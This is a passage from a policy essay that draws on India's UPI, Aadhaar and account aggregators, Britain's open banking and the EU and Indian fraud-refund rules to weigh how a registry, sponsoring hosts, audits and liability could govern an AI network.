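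- 50 balance checks per user on each app in any 24 hours, and only when the user asks, as Onmanorama's *New UPI rules effective from August 1* (2025) reported
- 25 requests per user on each app for a list of accounts, and three status checks per payment, according to IBS Intelligence
- scheduled automatic payments only before 10 am, between 1 pm and 5 pm, or after 9.30 pm
- restrictions on other automated requests during the busiest hours, from 10 am to 1 pm and from 5 pm to 9.30 pm, as BOOM's *NPCI Rolls Out New Limits On UPI Balance Checks, Among Other Guidelines* reported

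The limit of 50 can't reduce the total load much. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, put the number of UPI users at 450 million in October 2026. If each made 50 balance checks a day on a single app, the switch would receive 22.5 billion a day, about 30 times the number of payments. The limit mainly stops a faulty app from repeating the same request thousands of times. The ban on automatic balance checks and the restrictions at peak hours probably do more to protect the network as a whole.

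NPCI sets these limits centrally and can count the requests that reach its switch, but makes the sponsoring banks control the flow. The banks had to sign an undertaking by 31 August 2025 that they had limited and queued their requests. Failing to comply could lead to penalties, a freeze on new users, or restricted access to UPI, according to Outlook Money.

This arrangement would suit an AI network. The switch operator could set a limit for each app, have the hosts apply it, and compare their reports with its own counts.

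Writing a rule centrally doesn't guarantee that members follow it, though. NPCI's 2020 *Guideline on Usage of UPI APIs* already allowed only customers to start a balance check. NPCI restated this rule five years later, which suggests that some apps had not complied.

### The 30% cap

NPCI has had much more trouble with its market-share rule. In November 2020 it announced that no third-party app could handle more than 30% of UPI payments by number, measured over the previous three months. NPCI's *OC 97 Guidelines for TPAPs in UPI* makes the app and its sponsoring bank jointly responsible for staying below the cap. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *UPI transaction caps set for third party app providers* (2020) describes the cap as one of several measures to address the systemic risk of relying on a few operators.

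According to The NFA Post, NPCI enforces the limit in steps. It sends a first alert when an app reaches 25–27%. At 27–30% it sends another, and the app must show what it is doing to stay below the limit. Above 30%, the app and its banks must stop signing up new users unless NPCI grants an exemption. Existing users can still make payments.

Apps that were already over the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and then to 31 December 2026. A third extension is now likely, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026), but it would probably be shorter than the earlier ones. NPCI had made no decision by 30 November. In October 2026 PhonePe had 45.1% of payments and Google Pay had 31.9%. Their combined share of 77% was down from 85.1% two years earlier, but both were still over the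 cap.

The delay is partly financial. Asbe blames the concentration on the lack of a workable business model for newer apps, since users can switch easily. NPCI planned to charge merchants 0.4% on many payments above ₹2,000 and share the proceeds with apps and banks, which would have given smaller apps money to attract customers. It postponed the fee from 15 October until after Diwali. By 19 November the fee still had no new date, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Paytm, Pine Labs Shares Tumble as UPI Transaction Fee Rollout Delayed* (2026).

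Even strict enforcement would work slowly. If PhonePe's existing users kept paying as often as they do now, UPI would have to grow by half, entirely through other apps, before PhonePe's share fell to 30%. UPI handles about 750 million payments a day. At the billion a day that Asbe hopes to reach, PhonePe would still have about 34%.

PhonePe's managers dispute the need for a cap. Nigam argues that 600 million people have yet to join UPI and that nothing stops rivals from competing for them. Rahul Chari, the company's co-founder, calls systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" because customers can replace one UPI app with another. This argument is fair for payments, since the farmer's money stays in the same bank account whichever app they use. It is weaker for AI apps, where changing provider may mean losing years of conversation. An AI rulebook could reduce that problem by requiring apps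 to let users take their history with them.

NPCI runs the switch in both cases, but enforcing the two rules has very different consequences. Query limits inconvenience few people and help to prevent outages that affect everyone, while enforcing the cap means turning people away from the apps they want. Operators of an AI network who want a cap should therefore adopt it before launch, when no app is over the limit. They should also expect constant pressure to raise it, and UPI's own cap may yet be raised.

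### How a payment differs from an answer

UPI's central rules work partly because every payment request identifies the payer, the payee and the amount in a format that NPCI specifies. The switch can reject a faulty request without information about why the payment is being made. NPCI can also restrict what each type of message is used for. For example, its 2020 guideline allows apps to request a list of accounts only when a user is linking one.

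Questions to a model are free text, so a farmer asking about a sprayer and someone planning to poison a well send the same type of message. An AI rulebook can still standardise the information sent with the text, such as the app's identity, its registered purpose, the user's pseudonym and the model's version. Rules that depend on this information carry over from UPI fairly well.

A payment also has a result that the parties can check. NPCI's guidelines classify every payment between banks on UPI as a success or a failure. If a bank doesn't respond in time, NPCI treats the payment as declined and the money goes back. The banks must reconcile their own records with NPCI's reports, so if one recorded ₹15,000 instead of ₹1,500, the discrepancy would show up.

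If a model tells a farmer to use 200 millilitres of pesticide instead of 20, the app, the switch and the host all record a successful request. None of them has a record of the correct dose to check the answer against. A second model could check it, but might make the same mistake. A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, but nobody can undo the spraying once the farmer has acted on the answer.

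These differences also affect certification. NPCI can test whether a UPI app sends the right messages and uses the PIN library. A laboratory can test an AI app on a sample of questions, but users may ask questions quite different from those in the sample.

Fraud, however, makes payments look more like AI. If someone tricks the farmer into paying a fake insurance fee, the PIN is correct, the money arrives and UPI records a success. The PIN shows that the farmer approved the payment, but not whether the farmer understood who would receive it. To help with this, NPCI's guidelines have apps mark verified merchants' addresses, and Asbe wants to use AI to find fraud and mule accounts. After ten years of running a switch with fixed messages and licensed banks, NPCI is still looking for better ways to detect deception. An AI switch would have neither fixed messages nor licensed banks, so its operator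 should not expect to detect deception by checking individual requests.

### Could a host answer for apps?

The sponsoring bank is the part of UPI with no equivalent in India's AI plans. Sponsorship lets NPCI supervise many apps through a smaller number of regulated banks. Under the early guidelines, the sponsor must also compensate NPCI or other banks for any losses its technology contractors cause them through fraud or negligence. NPCI's newer security framework applies to third-party apps and technology suppliers as well as banks, according to KPMG's *Unified Payments Interface UPI information security compliance framework 2025* (2025).

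A model host could do much of this as the sponsor of an AI app. It could verify who owns the app, test its security, record its purpose, receive complaints that the app provider fails to resolve, and block the app's key. The sponsor wouldn't have to run every model the app uses, just as the sponsoring bank in UPI doesn't have to hold the customer's money. If Sarvam sponsored the farmer's app but another host ran the model for a particular question, Sarvam would be responsible for the app's identity and conduct, and the other host would be responsible for its own filter and the version of the model it ran.

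An AI host would be less able than a bank to pay when something goes wrong. Banks need a licence, and each UPI member has a settlement account at the Reserve Bank. NPCI can collect money from that account for unresolved transaction errors even after it suspends the bank. A small AI host may have no licence to lose and little money, so the rulebook would have to require a deposit or insurance before a host could sponsor anyone.

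Hosts might also be too lenient or too strict for commercial reasons. A host earns more when its apps send more requests, and one that runs its own apps might want to keep competitors out. Banks can have similar conflicts. Under the postponed merchant fee, a ₹5,000 purchase would normally bring in ₹20, of which the app would get ₹4 and its sponsor bank ₹2, according to the shares reported in The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026). A bank that earns money from sponsoring a very large app may hesitate to discipline it, especially if another bank is willing to take over as sponsor.

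Small apps could have the opposite problem. Suppose a yearly audit costs a host ₹2 lakh (200,000 rupees) and the host earns a 10% profit on what an app spends. The app would have to spend ₹20 lakh a year for the host to recover that cost. A publicly funded body might have to sponsor apps below that size, or the rulebook could let low-volume apps pass a simpler check.

Sponsorship is worth copying for identity, security and complaints, but the sponsor should not be liable for every statement an app's model produces. A bank can verify that an app sends payments correctly, but a host can't verify all the farming advice, legal information and medical answers its apps will give. If the host were liable for all of them, it would probably sponsor only its own apps and those of a few large companies.

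### A precedent without a statute

Kapur and Narayanan (2026), in *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, advise governments to learn from digital public infrastructure such as UPI without treating it as a comprehensive blueprint for AI. AI needs far more capital, and they ask whether the earlier systems offer any guidance on how to finance it. They recommend that governments adapt open models to local conditions instead of building their own, and they favour "lighter, more frugal" infrastructure. They also want direct spending on public goals that private companies won't pursue. Their objections are mostly about money and priorities, but the differences between payments and AI answers are also a reason not to treat UPI as a comprehensive blueprint for safety.

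An Indian white paper is more favourable to applying the approach to AI. Yet it too suggests that governments could begin with lighter elements such as directories, access protocols and registries, according to GovInsider's *India looks towards a DPI approach to open up AI infrastructure*. A network that began this way could check members and publish standards before anyone decided whether to build a switch. But it would initially lack most of NPCI's power, which comes from running the switch that every payment goes through.

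These systems also have a weaker legal basis than their size suggests. *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) points out that no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or attaches safeguards to it. Aadhaar has its own law, but a non-profit company, NPCI, runs UPI. NPCI decides who may join and on what terms, yet no law classifies it as a regulator, and it falls outside the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request records from public bodies.

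NPCI also promotes its own payment app, BHIM, which competes with the apps NPCI regulates. In 2016, a committee commissioned by the finance ministry recommended that India separate the running of payment infrastructure from its regulation, but the advice was not binding. BHIM has only about 1% of UPI's payments, so there is little sign that NPCI has used its position to win customers. The same conflict of interest could be more serious on an AI network, where an operator could send requests to its own model.

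UPI has some legal support from the 2007 Act and the Reserve Bank. The Act covers payment systems, so an AI switch would need its own legal basis or have to rely on contracts between members.

Digi Yatra, an airport check-in system that uses facial recognition, shows why the law should also require an independent check before launch. The government maintained that passengers' data was stored on their phones and shared only with airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the app was sending data to cloud servers associated with the private company that built it. By then the app had millions of users, and no statute had required a public, independent assessment. India's data protection Act requires yearly assessments and audits only from organisations that the government designates as significant.

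An AI operator might similarly promise that its switch can't read anyone's questions. A statute could require independent engineers to test that promise before the first app connects and publish what they find. It could also bring the operator under the Right to Information Act and stop it from running models or apps that compete with its members'.

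## Aadhaar and open banking: enforcing rules without central inspection

If people's questions never reached the operator of an AI network, the operator wouldn't have to promise not to read them. Aadhaar and open banking partly work this way. In each, a central body decides who may take part and what duties participants have, but learns little about what they do for each customer.

### One identity check

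Suppose the cotton farmer applies for a crop loan and the bank wants to confirm the farmer's identity with a fingerprint. Only the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government agency that runs Aadhaar, can compare the print with its records. The bank is a "requesting entity", an organisation that UIDAI has approved to ask for such checks. According to UIDAI's *Requesting Entities*, it connects to the central database through an authentication service agency, unless it becomes one itself. UIDAI's *Information Security Policy for ASA* describes that agency's job as providing secure network connections and related services. The check works like this:

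1. The bank tells the farmer, in the local language, what it will learn, how it will use the information and how else the farmer could prove their identity. It then asks for consent.
2. A certified scanner reads the fingerprint and encrypts it with a new key. The key itself is then encrypted with UIDAI's public key, so the bank can't read the print.
3. The bank signs the request and sends it to the connecting agency, which passes it to UIDAI.
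4. UIDAI decrypts the print, compares it with the farmer's record and answers yes or no. For some checks it also returns signed details such as a name and address, but never fingerprints or iris scans.
5. The bank notifies the farmer of the result by text message or email, giving its own name and the purpose of the check.

UIDAI learns which bank checked the farmer's identity and when. Because the Parliament of India's *Aadhaar Act 2016* forbids UIDAI to collect or keep any information about the purpose of a check, it doesn't learn whether the farmer wanted a loan or a savings account. The bank's name still reveals something, and a cancer hospital's name would reveal much more. An AI registry that logged every lookup would have a similar problem.

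The government can still limit purposes, because it approves them in advance. For example, a notification from the Department of Personnel and Training (2025) refers to a permission that lets the National Recruitment Agency check the identity of people involved in public examinations, on a voluntary basis. If the agency used its access for something else, UIDAI's records of individual checks would not show it, so an auditor would have to find the misuse in the agency's own records.

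### What the bank must do

Most of the detailed duties fall on requesting entities. Under the Act, the bank may use the farmer's identity information only for purposes it has explained clearly in writing. UIDAI's *Compliance checklist for verification of information furnished by applicant* (2024) also rules out "umbrella consent", in which a customer agrees once to let the bank pass their details to other organisations.

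A bank can't normally refuse service to someone who declines an Aadhaar check, but there are large exceptions. Parliament can make a check compulsory by law, and governments can require one for subsidies. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reported that households would need a biometric check to buy subsidised cooking gas from 1 October 2026. A household that can't afford gas at full price has little choice. An AI network would weaken consent in the same way if farmers had to accept its data rules to get the government's farming advice.

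Neither the bank nor the scanner may store the fingerprint. The bank must keep a log of each check, with the request, the answer and the farmer's consent, but without the Aadhaar number or biometrics. UIDAI's *Compliance checklist for certifying compliance with controls* requires it to keep these logs available for two years and archive them for another five. The bank must also run software to detect fraud in its own checks and pay for an outside audit every year.

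Smaller organisations can use Aadhaar through an existing requesting entity, much as payment apps join UPI through a sponsoring bank. The requesting entity must get UIDAI's approval for each organisation. It must also either develop and digitally sign the authentication software that the organisation uses, or supply the organisation with signed components. This gives the requesting entity more control than a promise to follow the rules would. An AI host that sponsored small apps could similarly supply the component that logs users in and attaches their pseudonyms to requests.

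An organisation that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees) for each contravention, plus up to ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees) for every day it continues. An inquiry can begin only if UIDAI makes a complaint, and one of UIDAI's own officers decides the case. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal, and then to the Supreme Court on a substantial question of law. But a farmer whose bank misused their data can't start this process, and UIDAI may hesitate to if the case would expose its own poor supervision. An AI rulebook should let users and other members bring complaints, and have someone outside the registry decide them.

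Holding members at the edge responsible is also unfair when they lack control. In 2026, the Delhi government told its departments to keep Aadhaar numbers in encrypted vaults, either their own or a shared one managed by the government's IT department. Daily Pioneer's *Delhi to roll out Aadhaar Data Vault system* (2026) reports that a department using the shared vault is responsible for any lapse in storing or retrieving numbers through it, but can't delete the numbers it has stored. UPI's early guidelines put sponsoring banks in a similar position over NPCI's PIN software.

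### The court's limits and the return of private companies

The Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four to one in September 2018 but narrowed it considerably. *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), lists the main changes. The court struck down the part of section 57 that had let companies and individuals seek Aadhaar checks. It also struck down a regulation that let UIDAI archive records of checks for five years, and barred UIDAI from keeping them for more than six months.

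Since then, a bank's records have lasted much longer than UIDAI's. Investigators can still find out what happened at one bank years ago, but they have to go to that bank. No central archive lists every bank, hospital and ministry that checked the farmer's identity over those years. This is a good precedent for letting hosts in an AI network keep records that the centre may not collect.

Less than a year later, Parliament gave private companies another way to use Aadhaar. An amendment in force from July 2019 lets them run identity checks if another Act permits it, or if the government approves the purpose as being in the interest of the state. The amendment also tightened the rules on disclosing UIDAI's records. A court order for disclosure must now come from a High Court judge, who has to give the person concerned a hearing. For national security, a senior civil servant can order disclosure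 without a judge, subject to review by a committee of other senior officials. These rules give more protection than the general power to order decryption.

Rules of 31 January 2025 widened private access again, covering services "in the public interest" in areas such as online shopping, travel, hospitality and health. MeitY's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) explains that a company applies through the relevant ministry, UIDAI examines the application, and the IT ministry decides on UIDAI's recommendation. The Hitavada's *Government amends Aadhaar Act* (2025) reported this alongside the court's earlier description of section 57 as "susceptible to misuse". Unlike section 57, the new rules require approval of each proposal. But nearly any hotel could argue that faster check-in serves the public, so the protection depends on how often officials refuse.

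In December 2025, UIDAI expanded offline verification, which lets an organisation check a person's identity without contacting UIDAI. The person's phone holds a credential that UIDAI has digitally signed. A hotel, for example, can verify the signature itself, and the person can choose to share a name but not an address. UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025* (2025) require organisations that use this method to register and to verify people only for lawful purposes. UIDAI can penalise organisations that refuse to cooperate with an audit. If it rejects an application to register, it must give its reasons within 15 days, but the applicant can only ask UIDAI itself to reconsider.

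By November 2026, 300 organisations had registered, according to Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026). UIDAI hopes their offline verification will replace the common and unlawful habit of keeping photocopies of Aadhaar cards. Yet organisations that check a paper copy or a QR code don't have to register, according to Ikigai Law's *Aadhaar Authentication And Offline Verification Amendment Rules* (2025). A careless hotel can therefore avoid supervision by continuing to check paper copies. As of September 2026, UIDAI's *Gazetted Notifications* listed no later amendment to these regulations.

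UIDAI is now moving some online checks away from the centre too. In September 2026 it launched software that lets banks run face checks on their own servers, as Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026) reported. UIDAI handles about 100 million checks a day and is preparing for 250 to 300 million. A break-in at one bank should not expose the central database, but each bank becomes responsible for securing its own checks, and UIDAI will probably have less direct evidence of whether banks do this properly.

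### Missing audits and silicone fingerprints

Rules for members are of little use if nobody checks compliance. CAG's *Security of Aadhaar Information System* found that many of the compulsory yearly audits had not taken place.

| Year | Requesting entities | Audited by an outside auditor | Audited by UIDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 355 | 121 | 8 |
| 2017–18 | 308 | 110 | 29 |
| 2018–19 | 204 | 106 | 8 |

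The connecting agencies did worse. In 2018–19, outside auditors examined 9 of the 27, and UIDAI examined one. UIDAI replied that the share of requesting entities submitting audits had risen from about 35% to 52%, but the number of audits hardly changed, so much of that rise came from a fall in the number of entities.

The auditor also looked at older fingerprint scanners, which did not encrypt the print inside the device. UIDAI had planned to stop accepting them in June 2017 but extended the deadline to April 2018. Organisations made nearly 3.85 billion electronic requests for customers' details in the year to March 2018, and UIDAI could not show that their software had been unable to store fingerprints. The auditor did not establish that anyone had stored them. UIDAI had asked for audit reports on this software by March 2017 but received none by then.

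A rough calculation shows why the missing audits matter. If UIDAI audits 8 of 204 organisations in a year, each has about a 4% chance of being audited. Suppose an audit always detects any breach and leads to today's maximum fine of ₹1 crore. The expected fine for a breach is then about ₹4 lakh a year, so an organisation that cares only about money would skip any safeguard costing more than that. The national auditor recommended that UIDAI audit everyone within three years, which would raise the expected fine to about ₹33 lakh a year. Daily penalties would raise both figures for a long breach. The auditor also recommended that UIDAI consider suspending organisations that miss their yearly audit, which would require no proof of any other breach.

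Fraud in the Aadhaar Enabled Payment System (AePS) exposed another weakness at the edge. AePS, which NPCI operates, lets people withdraw cash from a shopkeeper or other local agent with an Aadhaar number, the name of their bank and a fingerprint. They don't need a card or a phone, which is useful in villages without a bank branch. According to the Reserve Bank, more than 370 million people used it in 2023.

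Criminals found fingerprints on land deeds that state governments had put online, sometimes alongside Aadhaar numbers. They made silicone copies and used them to withdraw money, in some cases with the help of a dishonest agent. The government's cybercrime centre linked about 11% of the financial cybercrime cases it analysed for 2023 to AePS, a high share for a system that many people use only for small withdrawals.

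In these cases UIDAI could correctly match a fingerprint to its records and confirm the farmer's identity while the farmer was somewhere else. Recording the purpose of each check would not have helped, because the recorded purpose would have been an ordinary withdrawal.

UIDAI responded in 2023 by improving the one thing it could observe, the fingerprint scan, with a stronger test for live fingers. Its checklist now requires scanners to send both an image of the finger and a map of its ridge details in one encrypted block. The Reserve Bank made banks supervise the agents, whom UIDAI couldn't observe. Its rules of June 2025, in force since January 2026, require banks to verify agents as carefully as they verify customers. Banks must also check an agent again after three months without activity, and watch for transactions that don't fit the agent's location or usual volume.

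### Britain's directory and direct connections

Open banking lets people give an app access to accounts they hold elsewhere, for example to see all their spending in one place. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises the apps. A separate company, Open Banking Limited, runs a directory of approved banks and apps. The largest banks fund the company under an order from the competition regulator.

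Suppose someone connects a budgeting app to a bank account. The connection takes four steps:

1. After the FCA has authorised the app's provider, it joins the directory and gets digital certificates. These identify the provider and its permitted roles, such as reading accounts or starting payments.
2. The app contacts the customer's bank directly. The bank verifies the certificate and checks that the provider still has permission.
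3. The customer logs in with the bank, not the app, and approves access to particular accounts.
4. The bank gives the app a token, a code that works only for what the customer approved. The app uses it to fetch the data from the bank.

The directory is a registry in the sense used for AI networks. Its operator can remove a provider, but never receives the customer's balance or spending. A bank can also block an app when it has good evidence of fraud or unauthorised access, and must then report this to the FCA. This lets the member that sees a problem act first, while the regulator can later check whether the bank was really trying to keep out a competitor. (Refunds for payments that go wrong follow separate rules.)

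The FCA has also moved duties between members. Customers once had to log in with their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected, and many gave up. Since 2022, the app has instead asked them to confirm that they still want the connection. This is more convenient, but it relies on a company that benefits when customers stay connected.

### India's blind messengers and Australia's accredited recipients

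India's account aggregators are companies that the Reserve Bank licenses to pass financial records between institutions with the customer's consent. They can't read the data they carry. More than 100 million people had linked accounts by late 2025.

If the farmer's lender wants six months of bank statements, it asks through an aggregator. The farmer approves a digital consent record listing the data, the purpose, the period covered and how long the lender may keep it. The lender then picks a secret number a and sends the value gᵃ to the farmer's bank through the aggregator, where g is a public value. The bank picks its own secret b and returns gᵇ with the encrypted statements. Both can calculate gᵃᵇ, from which they derive the key. The aggregator has seen only gᵃ and gᵇ, and can't feasibly work out gᵃᵇ from them. (The real system uses an elliptic-curve version of this method.)

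A dishonest aggregator might replace these values with its own and read the statements as they passed through. To prevent this, the lender and bank each need to sign their values in a way the other can verify. An AI switch that carried encrypted questions would need the same protection.

The aggregator can still reject a request for two years of statements if the farmer agreed to six months, and stop further requests when the farmer withdraws consent. But it can't tell whether the lender deletes the statements on time, because they are on the lender's machines.

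Australia's rules focus more on this last stage. Under its Consumer Data Right, which covers banking and energy, the competition regulator accredits companies before they can receive customers' data. Applicants must be "fit and proper", protect the data, belong to an outside scheme for settling disputes, and have adequate insurance. Those seeking full accreditation need independent assurance of their security. Smaller companies can join under a sponsor, with lighter checks. All must delete or de-identify data they no longer need.

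The regulator can enforce these rules without carrying the data. In 2025, National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 in penalties after the regulator alleged that it had not shared credit limits, or had shared inaccurate ones, when accredited companies asked for them on customers' behalf. A company that receives a wrong credit limit has a reason to complain, so members can expose each other's errors.

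| System | Who admits members | What the central body learns about a transaction | Duties at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar (online) | UIDAI, with government approval of many purposes | The person, the organisation, the time and the result | Get consent, store no biometrics, keep logs, arrange audits |
| British open banking | The FCA, with certificates from the directory | No account data | Check certificates, get the customer's approval, report blocked apps |
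| India's account aggregators | The Reserve Bank | The aggregator sees the consent terms but not the records | Keep to the consent, encrypt the records |
| Australia's Consumer Data Right | The competition regulator | No customer data | Protect and delete data, join a dispute scheme |

### An AI registry that never sees a question

In all four systems, a central body controls admission and the participants do most of the daily work. An AI registry could work the same way by issuing certificates to app providers and hosts after an outside audit. The farmer's question would then go straight from the app to the host. The host would have to run the compulsory filter and keep the records needed for monitoring. The app provider would register its users and tell them when a filter had blocked something, as banks tell customers about Aadhaar checks.

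The certificates could state each member's role, as they do in Britain, so a host would know which apps were verified veterinary ones. If certificates expired after six hours, an expelled member could use its last one for no longer than that, even if other members forgot to check the registry's list.

A consent record like the aggregators' could also be attached to each question. It would state whether the host may keep the text, for how long, and whether the host may use it for training. Hosts would still have to follow any law that requires them to keep data longer, but an auditor could compare their stored data with what users had agreed to.

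Aadhaar also uses the kind of separate pseudonyms that AI apps could use. UIDAI gives each requesting entity a different token for the same person, so two companies can't match their customer lists by comparing tokens.

### Can a centre enforce rules on content it can't read?

One objection is that a registry can't detect harmful content. If a host starts explaining how to poison wells, the registry will still list it as a member in good standing. UIDAI at least receives the fingerprint it verifies, whereas an AI registry would receive neither the user's question nor the host's answer.

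The registry can, however, require members that do see the text to check it. It can make a working filter a condition of membership, inspect the host's logs and send test questions through an ordinary app account. If a host skips its filter on a share q of requests, n test questions have a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of catching it at least once. For a host that skips 5% of requests, 60 tests give about a 95% chance. This assumes that the filter would normally block every test question and that the host can't recognise the tests, so testers would have to keep changing them.

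This reply is convincing when hosts are careless or cut corners to save money. It is much weaker when an app provider and a host collude, because neither will report the other and both can falsify their logs. Victims, police or other companies would then have to discover the harm. But a switch that reads everything might not catch such a pair either, since they could connect privately and send only innocent traffic through it.

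The more serious weakness, which India's auditor found, is that the supervisor may not supervise. More than 600 organisations use Aadhaar, so auditing each one every three years means about 200 audits a year. An AI network with 5,000 app providers would need nearly 1,700 a year on the same schedule. If the network had only 50 hosts, auditors could visit all of them every year. The hosts already have the readable text, so the registry should give them the strictest filtering and record-keeping duties, and should suspend any host that misses an audit.

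## Who pays when something goes wrong

Audits and suspensions can stop a careless host from doing more harm, but they don't compensate the people it has already harmed. Suppose the cotton farmer receives one of the fake insurance messages, calls the number in it and reads out a one-time password. The person who answers uses the password to take ₹40,000 from the farmer's bank account and disappears.

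Any rule about this loss has to settle who pays the farmer now, who bears the cost in the end, and who has to prove what happened. These can be three different parties. Payment regulators have worked on these questions for years, but lawmakers have hardly begun to address them for AI.

### Refund now, argue later

A customer of a Polish bank was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the fraudster took about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 15 October that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent (*Payment services*, 2026). The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer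 of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

The bank can then try to get the money back from the customer, but it has to prove gross negligence. This order matters in practice because a lawsuit over €700 is hardly worth the trouble to either side, so whoever holds the money during the argument will often keep it.

EU law takes the same approach when someone pays through a separate app. Under the 2015 Payment Services Directive, the bank refunds the customer, and the company behind the app must immediately compensate the bank if the app was at fault. The company has to prove that its part of the payment worked. The customer doesn't have to find out whose software failed, which would be as hard for them as for a farmer whose answer had passed through an app, a switch and a host.

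These rules cover payments that the customer didn't authorise. A proposed EU regulation would also protect people who send money to a fraudster posing as their own bank, but not those who send it to a fake insurer. The bank would have 15 business days to refund the customer or justify its refusal, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks would have until at least late 2028 to comply.

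The regulation also makes an online platform liable to the banks that refunded fraud victims if it fails to remove fraudulent content that someone has reported to it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. A similar rule for AI hosts would need a different trigger, because fraudsters usually send the finished message by text or WhatsApp and few victims could report it to the host. The trigger could instead be a warning from the body that shares intelligence between hosts.

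### The ₹40,000 loss under India's new rules

The Reserve Bank of India revised its fraud rules on 24 June 2026 for transactions from 1 January 2027. Its *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on 'Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability'* (2026) lists seven sets of directions for different kinds of bank. The details below come from the Reserve Bank's directions for *Local Area Banks* (2026). Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* describes the same definition of fraud and the same time limits in the version for commercial banks.

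The farmer's bank has to prove any liability on the farmer's part. Economic Laws Practice's *ELP IBC Update* (2026) notes that the 2025 directions already put this burden on banks. It also describes a 2026 case in which the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about ₹38 lakh (3.8 million rupees) to a customer whose phone number fraudsters had taken over. The court held that the use of a one-time password was not enough to prove the customer negligent.

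The June rules are clearer about what follows from each cause.

| What caused the loss | What the customer gets back |
|---|---|
| The bank's negligence, such as failing to send alerts | Everything, even if the customer never reported the fraud |
| A failure at a payment app, telecom company or other intermediary | Everything, if the customer reports it within five days; after that, the bank's policy decides |
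| The customer's negligence, such as sharing a password | Part of a small loss |
| An unauthorised payment after the customer has reported the fraud | Everything |

The farmer read out the password, so the bank can probably prove negligence. The compensation then works like this:

1. The farmer is entitled to 85% of the loss, which is ₹34,000, or ₹25,000, whichever is less. The farmer therefore gets ₹25,000 and bears the other ₹15,000.
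2. The farmer's bank pays the ₹25,000 within five days of receiving the application.
3. The bank later reclaims ₹19,118 from the Reserve Bank and ₹2,941 from the bank that first received the stolen money. It bears the remaining ₹2,941 itself.

The figures match the Reserve Bank of India's March *Draft* for commercial banks (2026). The final text adds that when money goes abroad, the farmer's bank pays both banks' shares, a total of ₹5,882.

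If the police later recover ₹15,000, the net loss falls to ₹25,000 and the compensation to ₹21,250. The farmer keeps ₹11,250 of the recovered money, and the three contributors share the rest. The farmer ends up with ₹36,250, the same as if the police had recovered the money before the bank paid, so victims lose nothing by claiming early.

Customers could still wait a long time, because the bank has up to 45 days to decide a domestic case and 60 days to decide a cross-border one. The draft allowed 30 days for both. Only credit-card customers get a provisional credit within five days, and they can't spend it.

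The scheme pays ₹25,000 for a loss of ₹50,000, but nothing for any larger loss. Victims can claim only once, and only for frauds during the scheme's first year. They must report the fraud to both the bank and the national cybercrime service within five days. Still, the scheme is aimed at the typical case. TaxGuru quotes the Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, as saying that nearly 65% of digital frauds involve less than ₹50,000.

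The final version may exclude customers who are deceived into paying. The draft expressly covered a customer "tricked into willingly sending money to a scammer". The final definition mentions payments that a fraudster makes with stolen credentials and payments that a customer approves "under coercion or duress", but not payments made through deception alone. If the farmer had willingly sent ₹40,000 to pay a fake processing fee, the bank could argue that the scheme didn't apply.

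Economic Laws Practice reads the definition more broadly, to include impersonation scams. The rules also list ignoring a bank's warning about a likely scam as a kind of negligence, which makes most sense if the definition covers payments made in these scams. But the Reserve Bank removed the wording that most clearly covered such payments, and AI-written messages are good at persuading people to send money.

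The scheme also gives banks little reason to prevent fraud that relies on deceiving careless customers. In the example, each bank pays about 7% of the farmer's loss. Most of the compensation comes from a depositors' fund of ₹85,000 crore (850 billion rupees), according to PTI's *RBI announces Rs 25k compensation to bank customers hit by digital fraud* (2026). The fund, which holds unclaimed deposits, can help many victims, but the banks that let the fraud through bear little of the cost.

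### Britain's equal split

Britain makes payment firms bear much more of the loss. Since October 2024, a firm whose customer is deceived into sending money to a fraudster has had to reimburse the customer, up to £85,000 per claim. It recovers half from the firm that received the money. The sending firm can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse the claim if it proves the customer was grossly careless.

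The best evidence on how this has worked is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim approves the payment. The monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a drop equivalent to £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%.

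The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher reimbursement rate than Frontier Economics does, 88% for the 18 months to March 2026. The regulator counts only claims that qualify under the rule, while Frontier Economics also includes losses the rule doesn't cover, such as some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The rule seems to have had its clearest effect on receiving firms, which previously didn't have to pay half. Many improved their checks for mule accounts. One firm's chief executive led a review of its fraud controls, and the firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Making a company pay for harm it can help prevent can change what it does, even if the victim isn't its customer. This gives some support to proposals to make AI hosts share the cost of fraud.

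It is harder to tell how much fraud the rule prevented, because it took effect for every firm at once and there was no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms with the worst earlier records, which fits the rule having worked, but unusually bad figures often improve anyway.

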